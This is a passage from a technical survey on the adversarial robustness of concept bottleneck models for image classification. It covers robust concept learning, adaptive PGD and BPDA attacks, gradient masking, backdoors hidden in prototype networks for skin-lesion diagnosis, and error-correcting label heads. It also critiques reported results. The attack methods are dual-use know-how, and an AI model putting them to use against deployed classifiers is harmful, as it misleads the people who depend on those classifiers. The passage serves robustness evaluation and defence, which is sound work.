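Suppose an alteration lowers a crow's "black wing" score from 0.95 to 0.30. The altered photograph keeps its original concept labels, so the loss is high and training pushes the score back up.

Anyone who implements RCL should follow the paper's text rather than its pseudocode. The text defines L_adv in terms of the concepts, as above, but the pseudocode computes it from the label. A model trained with the pseudocode's loss would learn to predict the label correctly on these images, but not necessarily the concepts.

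On CUB, RCL reduced erasure from 59% to 23% with hybrid training and from 66% to 32% with joint training. The joint version had the lower introduction rate, at 13% compared with 23% for the hybrid. But an appendix table lists the hybrid version's introduction rate as 7% at the same budget, and as 12% and 14% at larger ones. An attacker should not do worse with a larger budget, so the 23% is hard to reconcile with the appendix, and it is unclear which version resists introduction better.

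RCL also made the bird model less accurate. The share of mislabelled birds rose from 19% to 27% with joint training and from 21% to 28% with hybrid training. The eight-point rise with joint training is a large loss for a classifier, although Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without RCL as similar. On unaltered images, the hybrid version also got 18% of the 112 concepts wrong, or about 20 per bird, compared with 11% without RCL.

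### What a fixed label hides

An attack in these experiments counts as successful only if it leaves the label unchanged, so the success rates don't measure how often an attacker could change the label.

Suppose five concepts each have a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.4, and a constant subtracts 0.6, so "crow" leads "raven" by 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.2. Erasure stops as soon as a score drops below 0.5, so an erased concept may still score 0.49. Erasing one concept to that score lowers the lead by 0.4 × 0.41, to about 1.04. Erasing all five leaves a lead of 0.38, so the model detects none of the crow's concepts but still predicts "crow". An attacker who wants the label "raven" has to lower the scores further. With all five at 0.2, the lead is −0.2.

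With an erasure rate of 66%, the label can be robust or fragile, depending on how far beyond the threshold the attacker can push the scores and whether a single alteration can move several important concepts together. Sinha and colleagues include a baseline that they call a standard adversarial attack, which uses their own objective without the concept term. It erased only 1% of the bird concepts, and they do not report its effect on the label.

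The attacks show that an ordinary CBM's concept scores are easy to change, at least with this budget. That undermines any defence in which a person checks the concepts before trusting the label. RCL makes the scores harder to change, which should make the label harder to change too, but only an attack on the label would test this.

### An adaptive test of an image CBM

The attacks used to test defended classifiers have often been too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers included an adaptive attack, but it was often one that had broken an earlier defence and did not suit the new one. Tramèr's team substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than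 those in the original papers.

Their main advice is to begin with plain gradient steps against the complete defence and add complications only when those fail. For an image CBM, that suggests this procedure:

1. State the budget, and give the attacker the weights, thresholds and concept list.
2. Attack the label through both stages with PGD, from several random starting points. Run it once to get any wrong label and once for each particular wrong label.
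3. Attack the concept scores, choosing the targets so that the label should change.
4. Combine the label loss and the concept loss, and try several weightings.
5. Repeat with more steps until the success rate stops rising, and with budgets from very small to very large.
6. Count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

In the second step, the attacker needs the gradient of the label loss with respect to the pixels. The chain rule gives it as the product of two parts:

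∇ₓL = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_c L(h(c), y)

The vector ∇_c L describes how the loss changes with each concept score, and the matrix J_g describes how each score changes with each pixel. The attack therefore automatically finds the concepts that are both important to the label and easy to move. It also uses any leak, because the gradient does not depend on whether a score carries the meaning of its concept.

The third step is useful when that gradient is weak or misleading. To choose the targets, the attacker can use what Tramèr and colleagues call a feature adversary. The attacker picks a photograph of a raven and alters the crow image until its concept scores match the raven's, without using the label head. If the label head is linear, the attacker can instead use the formula from Sridhar to find the smallest change in the scores that flips the label.

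Making the concepts as wrong as possible is a poor attack on the label, because the attacker may use the whole budget on 20 concepts to which the label head gives no weight. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and the concept loss is not consistent. The combined loss has the same problem, so the weightings in the fourth step should include one that sets the weight of the concept loss to zero.

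If a person or an automatic detector also checks the concepts, the attacker has a second goal, which is to change the label while the concepts still look right. The combined loss then rewards a wrong label and penalises changes in the concept scores:

L_Y(h(g(x′)), y) − μ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

This attack is the reverse of the one Sinha's team tested. It is the most likely to find harmful leaks, because it can change the label only through small shifts in the scores.

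The attack should also account for every other part of the defence. If the model is random, as when Lockhart and colleagues average rounded concepts over dropout runs, the attacker should average the gradient over many runs at each step. If the defence corrects wrong concepts before choosing a label, an approach related to *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), the attack has to include that correction. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke used error-correcting codes.

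Zhang and colleagues attacked through a complete pipeline, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The pipeline begins with an image generator, and the attacker changed either the random code or the concept values that the generator uses to produce an image of a bird. The table gives accuracy under attack on images to which both models gave the same label before the attack.

| What the attacker changes | Budget | Ordinary network | CBM |
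|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's random code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Generator's random code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concept values | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concept values | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM held up better against changes to the code and worse against changes to the concepts. The second result makes sense, since changing a wing concept makes the generator draw a different wing, and a CBM is supposed to respond to that. But the experiment used generated bird images and a post-hoc bottleneck, and the attacker never edited pixels directly. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not replace an ordinary pixel-level test.

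### Why hard concepts can look robust

In a hard CBM, rounding adds a third factor to the gradient, the derivative of the rounded value with respect to the score. This derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The gradient is therefore zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, PGD never moves the image from its starting point. Accuracy under attack then barely differs from clean accuracy, and the tester may conclude that the model is robust.

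In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this a shattered gradient. It is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attacker uses to search for adversarial inputs but leaves the model vulnerable to them. They examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They concluded that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not mask gradients.

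Their remedy for shattered gradients, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. The model still rounds the scores when it predicts a label. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker treats the rounding step as if it passed the score on unchanged, so its derivative is 1 instead of 0. A steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.5 could also serve as the substitute. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software toolbox for such attacks, can apply BPDA to an existing defence in one line of code.

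For example, take a model that computes 2 × "black wing" + "black bill" − 1.5 from rounded scores and answers "crow" if the result is positive. The true gradient is zero. With the substitute, the attacker learns that lowering either score should help, and looks for pixel changes that do so. Suppose each step lowers both scores by 0.05:

| Step | Scores | Rounded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62, 0.55 | 1, 1 | 1.5 |
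| 1 | 0.57, 0.50 | 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.45 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.40 | 0, 0 | −1.5 |

The first step has no effect on the label head, and plain PGD would never have taken it. After the third step, the predicted label is wrong.

The attacker has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass, because an attack built on a soft copy of the model is less likely to work on the real one. For example, the smallest change that fooled the soft version of the face classifier no longer worked once the model rounded its scores. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made their attacks many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. They also warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is approximate.

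Unlike most defences, a CBM gives an attacker a second way around the rounding. The attacker can work out which yes-or-no answers would produce the wrong label, then push the corresponding scores across the threshold, because the scores before rounding are an ordinary smooth output. This is the third step of the procedure above, and it needs no substitute.

Soft concepts can mask gradients too. At a score of 0.9999, the slope of the score with respect to its raw number is only about 0.0001. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small slope alone doesn't weaken the attack. But once the raw number exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. The tester can avoid this by attacking the raw numbers instead of the scores.

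Sparse concept layers are also likely to mask gradients. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, keeps the k largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which numbers are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to the attacker's next step. The designers intended this effect. A purifier that keeps only a fixed number of concepts does much the same thing, and may mask gradients without anyone having intended it.

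### Signs of a weak evaluation

The table lists results that are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. The first five come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last comes from *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020).

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step succeeds more often than many small ones | The longer search has probably got stuck |
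| An attacker without the weights does better than one with them | Extra knowledge cannot hurt |
| Some images survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient is pointing the wrong way |
| A much larger budget brings no more success | It permits many changes that the smaller one forbids |
| A substitute gradient beats the real one | The real gradient is missing or misleading |

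The last check is especially convenient for a CBM. On a hard model, the substitute should easily outperform plain PGD, which would confirm that plain PGD was the wrong test. On a soft model, it should not outperform plain PGD, and if it does, something else is masking the gradient.

Some published results on CBMs look doubtful by these standards. On the knee X-rays, erasure against the hybrid version of RCL succeeded 1% of the time at budgets of 10, 15 and 20. RCL may work very well there, especially as a concept had to change by more than 2 to count as erased. But Sinha and colleagues do not report a budget large enough to make the attack succeed, so readers can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attack got stuck.

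In tests on generated birds, Zhang and colleagues found that random noise in the generator's code changed the CBM's label slightly more often than the ordinary network's, for instance 46.6% of the time against 42.2%. Yet the CBM did better when an attacker chose the change. Both findings could be right, since the differences under random noise were small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the CBM may also have done better because the gradient is less useful to an attacker when it passes through the concept layer. Repeating the test with an attack that uses no gradients would help to check this explanation.

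A tester should also check that the attack tests the claim being made. An attack that holds the label fixed gives little evidence about the label's robustness, as does an attack on one stage about the robustness of both stages together. The number of steps multiplied by the step size must be at least as large as the budget. When robustness figures come from a formula, the tester should likewise check which changes they cover. The very large figures Sridhar reports for the SPECTRA training method apply to direct edits to the concept scores, not to changes to a photograph.

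A weak attack can also undermine adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training rarely found real weaknesses. A hard CBM trained on attacks against its label would have this problem, since its zero gradients would leave the training images unchanged. RCL avoids this by attacking the concept scores before any rounding.

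Passing all of these checks does not prove that a model is robust, because a different search might still find a successful attack, and one is enough to show a weakness.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks are the main alternative to CBMs among image classifiers that are supposed to be interpretable. They compare parts of an image with stored patches from other images and choose a label based on the similarities. A user can see, for example, that a wing in the image was matched to a wing in a stored patch. But the patches aren't labelled with what they show, and the network measures similarity between its internal representations, so the patches it matches may not look similar to a person.

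*Birds look like cars* exploits this gap. The researchers trained a prototype network called ProtoViT on CUB. They then replaced each stored bird patch with the patch from a car photograph that had the closest internal representation, and retrained the last layer. The best version's accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, but the smallest network's fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. One altered network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight.

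The researchers also planted backdoors in a second prototype network, PIP-Net, which classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. A small mark in the corner of the picture reversed the diagnosis. During training, they kept the internal representation of a marked picture close to that of the unmarked one, so that the patches shown to the user would not reveal the mark. On the most vulnerable network, the attack succeeded for 91.0% of marked pictures, while accuracy on unmarked pictures fell from 87.6% to 87.5%. When they dropped the requirement that the representations stay close, the network could display misleading evidence for the new diagnosis, and the success rate rose to 97.3%.

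*Birds look like cars* recommends considering CBMs for secure applications. A concept predictor has to match labels that people supplied, so an attacker cannot exchange "black wing" for a car door without raising the concept loss. The argument is reasonable, but the paper does not test it. The paper also says that nobody had studied backdoor attacks on CBMs, although Lai and colleagues had described one, CAT, the year before.

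The advantage also depends on where the concepts come from. If the designer uses CLIP to score phrases, or names the features of a sparse autoencoder afterwards, no human label ties a score to what is in the picture. The link between them is again a similarity between internal representations, the same weakness that let cars stand in for birds. Leakage weakens the argument for hand-labelled concepts too, since a score can match its label and still encode other information.

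Prototype networks are also vulnerable to attacks that, unlike these two, alter a picture to fool a finished model that nobody has tampered with. According to *Birds look like cars*, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that a simple adversarial example can break ProtoPNet, an early prototype network. Zhang and colleagues provide a rough comparison with CBMs. They ran a prototype network called PixPNet on their generated birds with random noise in the generator's code. At one noise level, its label changed for 44.0% of the images, against 39.2% for an ordinary network. The gap was about the same size as the CBM's under random noise, although that test used other images and a different measure of noise.

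## Making the label survive wrong concepts

Robust concept learning makes the concept scores harder to change, but attackers can still change some of them. A designer can instead build the second stage to give the correct label even when some concepts are wrong. The robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC) does this by treating concepts as an error-correcting code, while SPECTRA trains the label head to keep every input far from the decision boundary.

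### Concepts as an error-correcting code

An error-correcting code protects a message by allowing only certain strings of symbols, called codewords. If noise damages a codeword, the receiver picks the codeword that differs from the damaged string in the fewest places. The number of places in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance. If any two codewords are at least d apart, the receiver can correct

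⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, applied this to classification. They gave each class a codeword, trained a yes-or-no classifier for each position, and chose the class whose codeword was closest to the classifiers' answers.

In a CBM, a class's list of concept values can serve as its codeword. Suppose the five concepts are black wing, black bill, black legs, black tail and black belly. A crow has all five and a gull has none, so d = 5 and the model can tolerate two wrong concepts. If an attacker hides the black wing and bill, the resulting list (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) is two changes away from the crow and three from the gull, so the answer is still "crow". If the attacker hides the black legs too, the answer becomes "gull".

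No third bird can differ from both the crow and the gull in all five concepts, because any bird that differs from the crow in all five is a gull. Separating more classes takes more concepts. To tolerate two errors, we would have to reserve for each of the 200 species in CUB its own combination of concepts and every combination within two changes of it. With 14 yes-or-no concepts, that is 106 combinations per species, or 21,200 in all, but only 16,384 exist. With 15 concepts there are enough.

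CUB's 112 concepts are enough to give species widely separated codes, but nobody chose them for that purpose. Dietterich and Bakiri noted that codes made of meaningful properties tend to have a very low minimum distance, because people often add a property just to separate two similar classes, which then differ in that property alone. The minimum distance is then 1, and the code cannot correct even one wrong concept.

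Labels survive wrong concepts much more often when the classes are far apart. Zhang and colleagues flipped random concepts in their image generator, regenerated the image and checked whether the label changed. On CUB, a single flip changed the CBM's label 45.0% of the time. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, five flips changed it only 0.7% of the time. The figures for an ordinary network were similar, at 42.7% and 0.7%, so the bottleneck explains little of the difference.

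### How RNPC chooses a label

RNPC builds on the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), a CBM that groups related concepts, such as "red" and "white", into one attribute, such as colour. A neural network, the attribute recogniser, gives a probability for every value of each attribute. The label head is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores how likely each label is for each combination of attribute values. NPC averages the circuit's answers over all combinations a:

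P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | a)

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao keep both trained parts and change only this rule. For each class k, let V_k be the set of attribute combinations that are common in the data and usually belong to that class. The neighbourhood N_k adds the uncommon combinations within r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ changes of them. RNPC scores each label y by

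score(y | x) = Σₖ P(a ∈ N_k | x) · Σ_{a ∈ V_k} P(y | a)

Suppose the recogniser normally gives a probability of 0.95 to the correct value of each of the crow's five concepts. An attacker reverses two of them, so that "black wing" and "black bill" each fall to 0.05. The combination (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) now has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.77. No bird in the training data had this combination, so the circuit's output for it is unreliable. If the circuit gives "gull" a probability of 0.7 there, NPC gives "gull" a probability of at least 0.54 and gets the label wrong.

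RNPC adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations within two changes of the crow's, for a total of 0.87. The combinations near the gull's total the other 0.13. The circuit only has to be evaluated on the two combinations it saw in training, so the label remains "crow". If the attacker reverses a third concept, the two totals swap and the label changes.

The new rule also needs less computation. With five digits as attributes, NPC has to evaluate the circuit for 100,000 combinations, whereas RNPC evaluates it only for the common ones.

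The disadvantage is that RNPC also "corrects" unusual inputs that nobody has attacked. If a bird from a rare species missing from the training data has a white wing but otherwise matches a crow's concepts, RNPC will label it a crow.

### What the theorems establish

Chen and Zhao measure robustness by how far an attack within the budget can shift the label probabilities. They use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes and runs from 0 to 1. For NPC they prove that

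shift in label probabilities ≤ shift in the probabilities of attribute combinations ≤ Σ (shift in each attribute's probabilities)

with each term taken at its worst within the budget and averaged over inputs. The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent once the image is known, so that the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. A further assumption, that the attributes contain everything the image reveals about the label, matters for NPC's accuracy but not for this result.

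Chen and Zhao conclude that the model's robustness depends only on the attribute recogniser, and that adding the circuit does not make the model less robust. That is a fair reading of the inequality, but the first step of the proof uses only the fact that the circuit's label probabilities add up to 1 for each combination, so any fixed table of label probabilities would give the same guarantee. The guarantee is also only an upper limit on how much the label probabilities can change. If an attack moves one concept's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, the theorem allows them to shift by as much as 0.9.

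For RNPC, the limit is the largest relative change in the probability of any class's neighbourhood. In the crow example, the probability of the gull's neighbourhood rises from 0.0012 to 0.13, a relative change of about 111. The label probabilities shifted by only 0.13 in total variation distance, which can never exceed 1, so a limit this large is uninformative.

The theorem that favours RNPC over NPC compares two such limits. It requires the recogniser to be random and to satisfy ε-differential privacy, which here means that no change within the budget multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε. With K attributes, RNPC's limit is e^(Kε) − 1. NPC's limit is larger by a factor of half the number of attribute combinations, which is 50,000 for five digits. In their test of this condition, Chen and Zhao set ε to 0.5, which gives RNPC a limit of about 11 with five attributes. Both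 limits are again above 1, and a higher limit for NPC does not prove that NPC does worse, so the evidence for RNPC has to come from the experiments.

### Results on digits

Each image in the MNIST-Add5 dataset shows five handwritten digits side by side. The digits are the attributes, and the task is to add them. Chen and Zhao allowed only ten of the 100,000 possible strings, including 63746, 09531 and 27854. Any two of the ten differ in all five places, so d = 5 and r = 2, as with the crow and the gull.

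The attack used PGD on one digit at a time, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11, or about 28 of the 255 brightness steps. It reduced the recogniser's accuracy on the attacked digit to nearly zero. NPC's accuracy on the sum fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Since the two models share their trained parts, the difference comes from the inference rule. On unaltered images, RNPC was 99.51% accurate and NPC 99.40%.

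When the attacker targeted two digits, RNPC's lead over the best of the other models was 37 percentage points. The lead tended to shrink when more than two were targeted, as expected from the limit on how many errors the code can correct. On a three-digit version, where the code corrects one error, the lead was up to 45 points when the attacker targeted one digit.

Chen and Zhao also varied r on MNIST-Add5. Accuracy under attack was highest at r = 2 and fell in both directions. At r = 5, every neighbourhood contains every string, so the image no longer affects the answer. This made the model perfectly stable under attack but only 29.9% accurate. It probably reached that accuracy because three of the ten strings add up to 26, which gives that sum the highest score for every image.

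The ten strings make the task much easier to defend than ordinary addition. Any two of them differ in every place, so any one digit identifies the whole string, and the image in effect repeats the answer five times. If all strings were allowed, 63746 and 63747 would have different sums but differ in only one place, so RNPC could not correct any errors.

### Attacks that spread from one attribute to others

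The traffic-sign experiment is closer to a real task. Each sign has four attributes: colour, shape, symbol and text. In the original German dataset, some signs differ in only one attribute, so r = 0. Chen and Zhao merged and dropped signs until they had four broad classes that differ from each other in at least three attributes, which gives r = 1.

Even so, RNPC did no better than NPC, and both lost some of their lead over ordinary CBMs as the attack budget grew. Attacking any single attribute also made the recogniser much less accurate on the others, which Chen and Zhao call attack propagation. In this dataset diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network trained to recognise white may learn to rely on the diamond shape. An attack that changes the predicted shape then changes the predicted colour too, and the code cannot correct two errors.

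Attacks can spread even between networks that share no layers, as they did in the recogniser, which had a separate small network for each attribute. Networks trained on the same correlated data can learn the same shortcuts.

Concept predictors for bird photographs probably have this problem too. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues restricted a concept predictor to small patches of each photograph and checked which patches it used. The predictor often relied on the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. CUB encourages such shortcuts by giving every photograph of a species the same concept labels. An attacker who alters the head might corrupt the predicted concepts for several other parts at once.

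Chen and Zhao reduced the spread with adversarial training. During training they attacked one randomly chosen attribute at a time and trained the recogniser to label every attribute correctly. Attacks on one attribute then did much less damage to the others, and both NPC and RNPC became more robust. They also suggested increasing d by listing an attribute more than once. But if the copies come from the same network, one mistake makes all of them wrong, so the larger distance gives no real protection.

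Work on ordinary error-correcting classifiers shows how much shared features matter. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) trained sets of 16 or 32 yes-or-no classifiers on CIFAR-10. In some sets, groups of two or four classifiers shared their early layers, while in others the classifiers shared nothing. The table gives accuracy under the strongest ℓ∞ attack on each set, with a budget of 0.031.

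| Code | Groups of four | Groups of two | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 classifiers, corrects 3 errors | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 classifiers, corrects 7 errors | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |

Separating the classifiers helped far more than lengthening the code. With independent classifiers, the longer code could correct more than twice as many errors but was no more robust.

Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, proved that shared errors can limit a code's protection even when the errors are random. If each classifier's noise is independent, the extra error it causes shrinks exponentially as the code's distance d grows. But if part of the noise affects all classifiers' evidence about a class together, the effective distance is capped, however long the code is. It never exceeds 10 when that shared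 noise has a variance of 0.2. An attacker can do more damage than random noise by searching for changes that fool many classifiers at once.

### The missing attack on the final label

Chen and Zhao use three kinds of attack (PGD in two norms and the Carlini–Wagner attack), all with the stated objective of making the model mispredict the chosen attributes. Their appendices add no attack on the final label.

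This objective is weak against RNPC because any wrong value for a digit satisfies it. Suppose an attacker changes three digits of 63746, whose sum is 26, and gets 15946. That string is at least three changes away from all ten allowed strings, so it is in no neighbourhood. RNPC's answer then depends on the probability left on other strings, and may still be right. If the attacker changes the same three digits to get 09546, the string is only two changes from 09531, and RNPC answers 18 instead of 26. The ten neighbourhoods cover 8,560 of the 100,000 strings, so errors that aren't coordinated to land in one will usually miss them all.

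An attacker can find coordinated changes by running PGD on RNPC's final score. The rule consists of sums and products of probabilities, so the attacker can use its gradient directly, without a substitute for rounding. Until someone runs this attack, the figure of more than 80% shows only how well RNPC withstands damage to one digit. Its accuracy may be lower against an attacker who wants a wrong sum.

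An earlier defence shows how large the gap can be. Verma and Swami reported in 2019 that their error-correcting classifier kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because it also kept nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. Accuracy stayed high because numerically unstable steps between the classifiers and the final answer masked the gradient. When they removed those steps and attacked the combined decision, accuracy fell below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five starting points each, brought it below 5%.

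A mathematical guarantee would remove the need to guess the best attack. Zhang and colleagues obtain one for concept flips by randomised smoothing. They randomly flip each concept in the generator with a fixed probability and redraw the picture, repeat this many times, and take the most common label. If the flip probability is 10%, an attacker who flips one concept makes some of the random outcomes nine times as likely. In the worst case, all the other labels come from those outcomes, so a combined share of 5.6% would grow to 50%. The most common label therefore needs a share of more than 94.4% to be safe from one flip. On CUB, the CBM's guarantees were no better than an ordinary network's, though smoothing made both more accurate under attack.

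These guarantees cover flips in the generator, not changes to pixels. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) is about formally verifying whole systems that combine a neural network with probabilistic reasoning. Such verification would cover RNPC's final label as well as its attributes.

### Distance to the decision boundary

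Sridhar's training method, SPECTRA, applies to soft concepts and a linear label head. It is designed to increase how far the concept scores must move before the label changes.

For one rival label, this distance is the correct label's lead divided by the length of w, the difference between the two labels' weights, as it was for the face classifier. The formula holds because changing the concept scores by δ changes the lead by w · δ. For a given length of δ, the lead falls most when δ points opposite to w, and it then falls by ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖.

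Suppose the scores are c = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the weight difference is w = (2, 1, −1) and there is no constant term. The lead is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.5. The length of w is √(4 + 1 + 1) = √6, so the distance is 2.5/√6, or about 1.02. The attack changes the scores by about −0.83, −0.42 and +0.42, giving about (0.07, 0.38, 0.52), where the two labels tie. Doubling all the weights would double both the lead and the length of w, so the distance would not change.

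This distance has a limit. If two classes differ in d yes-or-no concepts, their concept lists are √d apart in the ℓ2 norm. The best boundary runs halfway between them, at a distance of √d/2 from each. For the crow and the gull, that distance is √5/2, or about 1.12.

SPECTRA adds a third term to the usual concept and label losses:

L = L_C + L_Y − λₛ · log(1 + ρ²)

Here ρ is the distance to the nearest boundary and λₛ sets the strength of the new term. A larger distance always lowers the loss. As Sridhar writes it, the term uses the annotated concept values rather than the predictor's scores, so it directly trains only the label head. The formula also ignores which side of the boundary a bird is on, so a bird far on the wrong side can count as very safe.

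### Checking SPECTRA's headline result

Sridhar's abstract reports that SPECTRA raises the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original model. The results, for 15 bird species and 312 concepts, show that these two achievements belong to different models:

| Strength λₛ | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
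| 0.075 | 73.3% | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The model with a distance above 4,200 has an accuracy of 61.6%, 10.6 points below the undefended model. The loss of about two points is for the model with a distance of 14.3, the setting Sridhar recommends. The paper's text gives a distance of over 4,000 for λₛ = 0.092, but its table gives 236.

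A distance of 4,200 is impossible for a model that works, because two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If a correctly labelled bird were more than 17.7 from every boundary, the model would give that bird's label to every possible list of scores. It would then label all 15 species the same and be right about 7% of the time, not 61.6%.

A few very large distances do not explain the figure either. A bird's "attackability" is the reciprocal of its distance from a boundary, and the reported distances match the reciprocal of the average attackability. This is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest distances. For it to reach 4,249, at most 0.4% of the birds could be within 17.7 of a boundary.

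Even 14.3 is too large, because two correctly labelled birds of different species that were both that far from a boundary would have to be at least 28.6 apart. Fifteen points in this space can be at most 12.9 apart on average, so if we take one correctly labelled bird from each species, their average distance to a boundary cannot exceed about 6.5.

The way Sridhar computes the attack may account for the large numbers. The algorithm normally returns a solution that makes the target label beat every other label by a preset margin, using equations where inequalities would do. This can be much longer than the shortest attack. Suppose an attack has to satisfy

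δ₁ ≥ 1 and δ₁ + 0.001 δ₂ ≥ 2

The change (2, 0) satisfies both conditions and has length 2. If both must hold with exact equality, the only solution is (1, 1000), which is 500 times as long. The problem gets worse as the rows of weights become more alike, which could happen under a penalty that shrinks the differences between labels. The paper also allows the simpler formula for a single rival and does not make clear which formula produced the table.

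The results up to λₛ = 0.079 pass the geometric check, because two birds that are each 1.97 from the boundary between them need to differ in only 16 of the 312 concepts. SPECTRA may therefore quadruple the distance to the boundary, from 0.46 to 1.97, while lowering accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Whether the protection reaches the pixels

A larger distance between concept scores helps against an attacker who edits the scores directly. Sridhar argues that it also helps against one who edits the photograph, since moving the scores by s takes a pixel change of at least s / L, where L is the most the predictor can amplify a change. But SPECTRA doesn't limit L. If training doubles both the distance and L, the guarantee against pixel changes stays the same.

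Sridhar also states a stronger theorem, that a larger change in the concept scores always needs a larger change in the pixels. A predictor with two pixels and two concepts disproves it. Its first concept score equals the first pixel value, and its second concept score equals one-tenth of the second pixel value. This predictor meets the theorem's conditions, with L = 1. Moving the first score by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 0.5, whereas moving the second by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 1. An attacker will use the concepts that are easy to move, so a label head can have a larger distance to its boundary and still be easier to attack through the photograph.

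The only evidence from changing pixels is two example photographs. In one, a PGD attack on an albatross's tail makes the undefended model predict "least auklet". In the other, noise on an albatross's breast makes it predict a different albatross species. The SPECTRA model's label stays the same in both. Two chosen examples cannot give a success rate, and Sridhar does not report an attack designed for the SPECTRA model. A proper test would run PGD through both stages of every model in the table, with the same pixel budget, and compare their accuracy on the whole test set.

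## Comparing a bottlenecked model with an ordinary one

To find out whether a concept layer makes a classifier harder to fool, a tester must also attack the same classifier without that layer. A CBM that keeps 40% accuracy under attack is useful as a defence only if an ordinary network would have kept less. Few studies have made this comparison, and their results conflict. Rasheed and colleagues found that a sequential CBM beat an ordinary network by 10.7 percentage points under one attack on bird photographs, while Zhang and colleagues found no general advantage on generated birds.

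### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two models should share a backbone, the large network that turns a picture into features, because a small change to the backbone can affect robustness on its own. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) compared ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal numbers. Removing batch normalisation raised accuracy from 0% to 8% under ℓ∞ attack but lowered it from 73% to 66% under ℓ2 attack.

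Both models should also be trained on the same images. A CBM gets concept labels as well, so any difference in robustness could come from the extra labels instead of the bottleneck. A third model can separate the two explanations if it is an ordinary network that also predicts the concepts, but on a side branch whose output isn't used to predict the class. If this model is as robust as the CBM, the bottleneck itself adds no robustness.

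If one model gets adversarial training, the other should get it too. Each also needs several training runs from different random starting points, since robustness can vary a lot between runs.

The attacker should have the same budget against both models, but the attack settings may need to differ. Twenty steps of PGD may be enough against an ordinary network but too few against a model that masks its gradients, so the tester should look for the strongest attack on each model separately. Testing at several budgets is better than testing at one, because which model is more robust may depend on the budget.

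The comparison also depends on which pictures are counted. Suppose an attack lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 80% to 40% and a CBM's from 72% to 39%. The ordinary network still labels more pictures correctly, but the CBM has lost fewer of its correct answers. Somebody choosing a model to deploy should compare accuracy under attack. To study how the concept layer changes an attack's effect, a researcher might instead compare the losses, or count only the pictures that both models labelled correctly before the attack.

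### Pixel attacks on digits and birds

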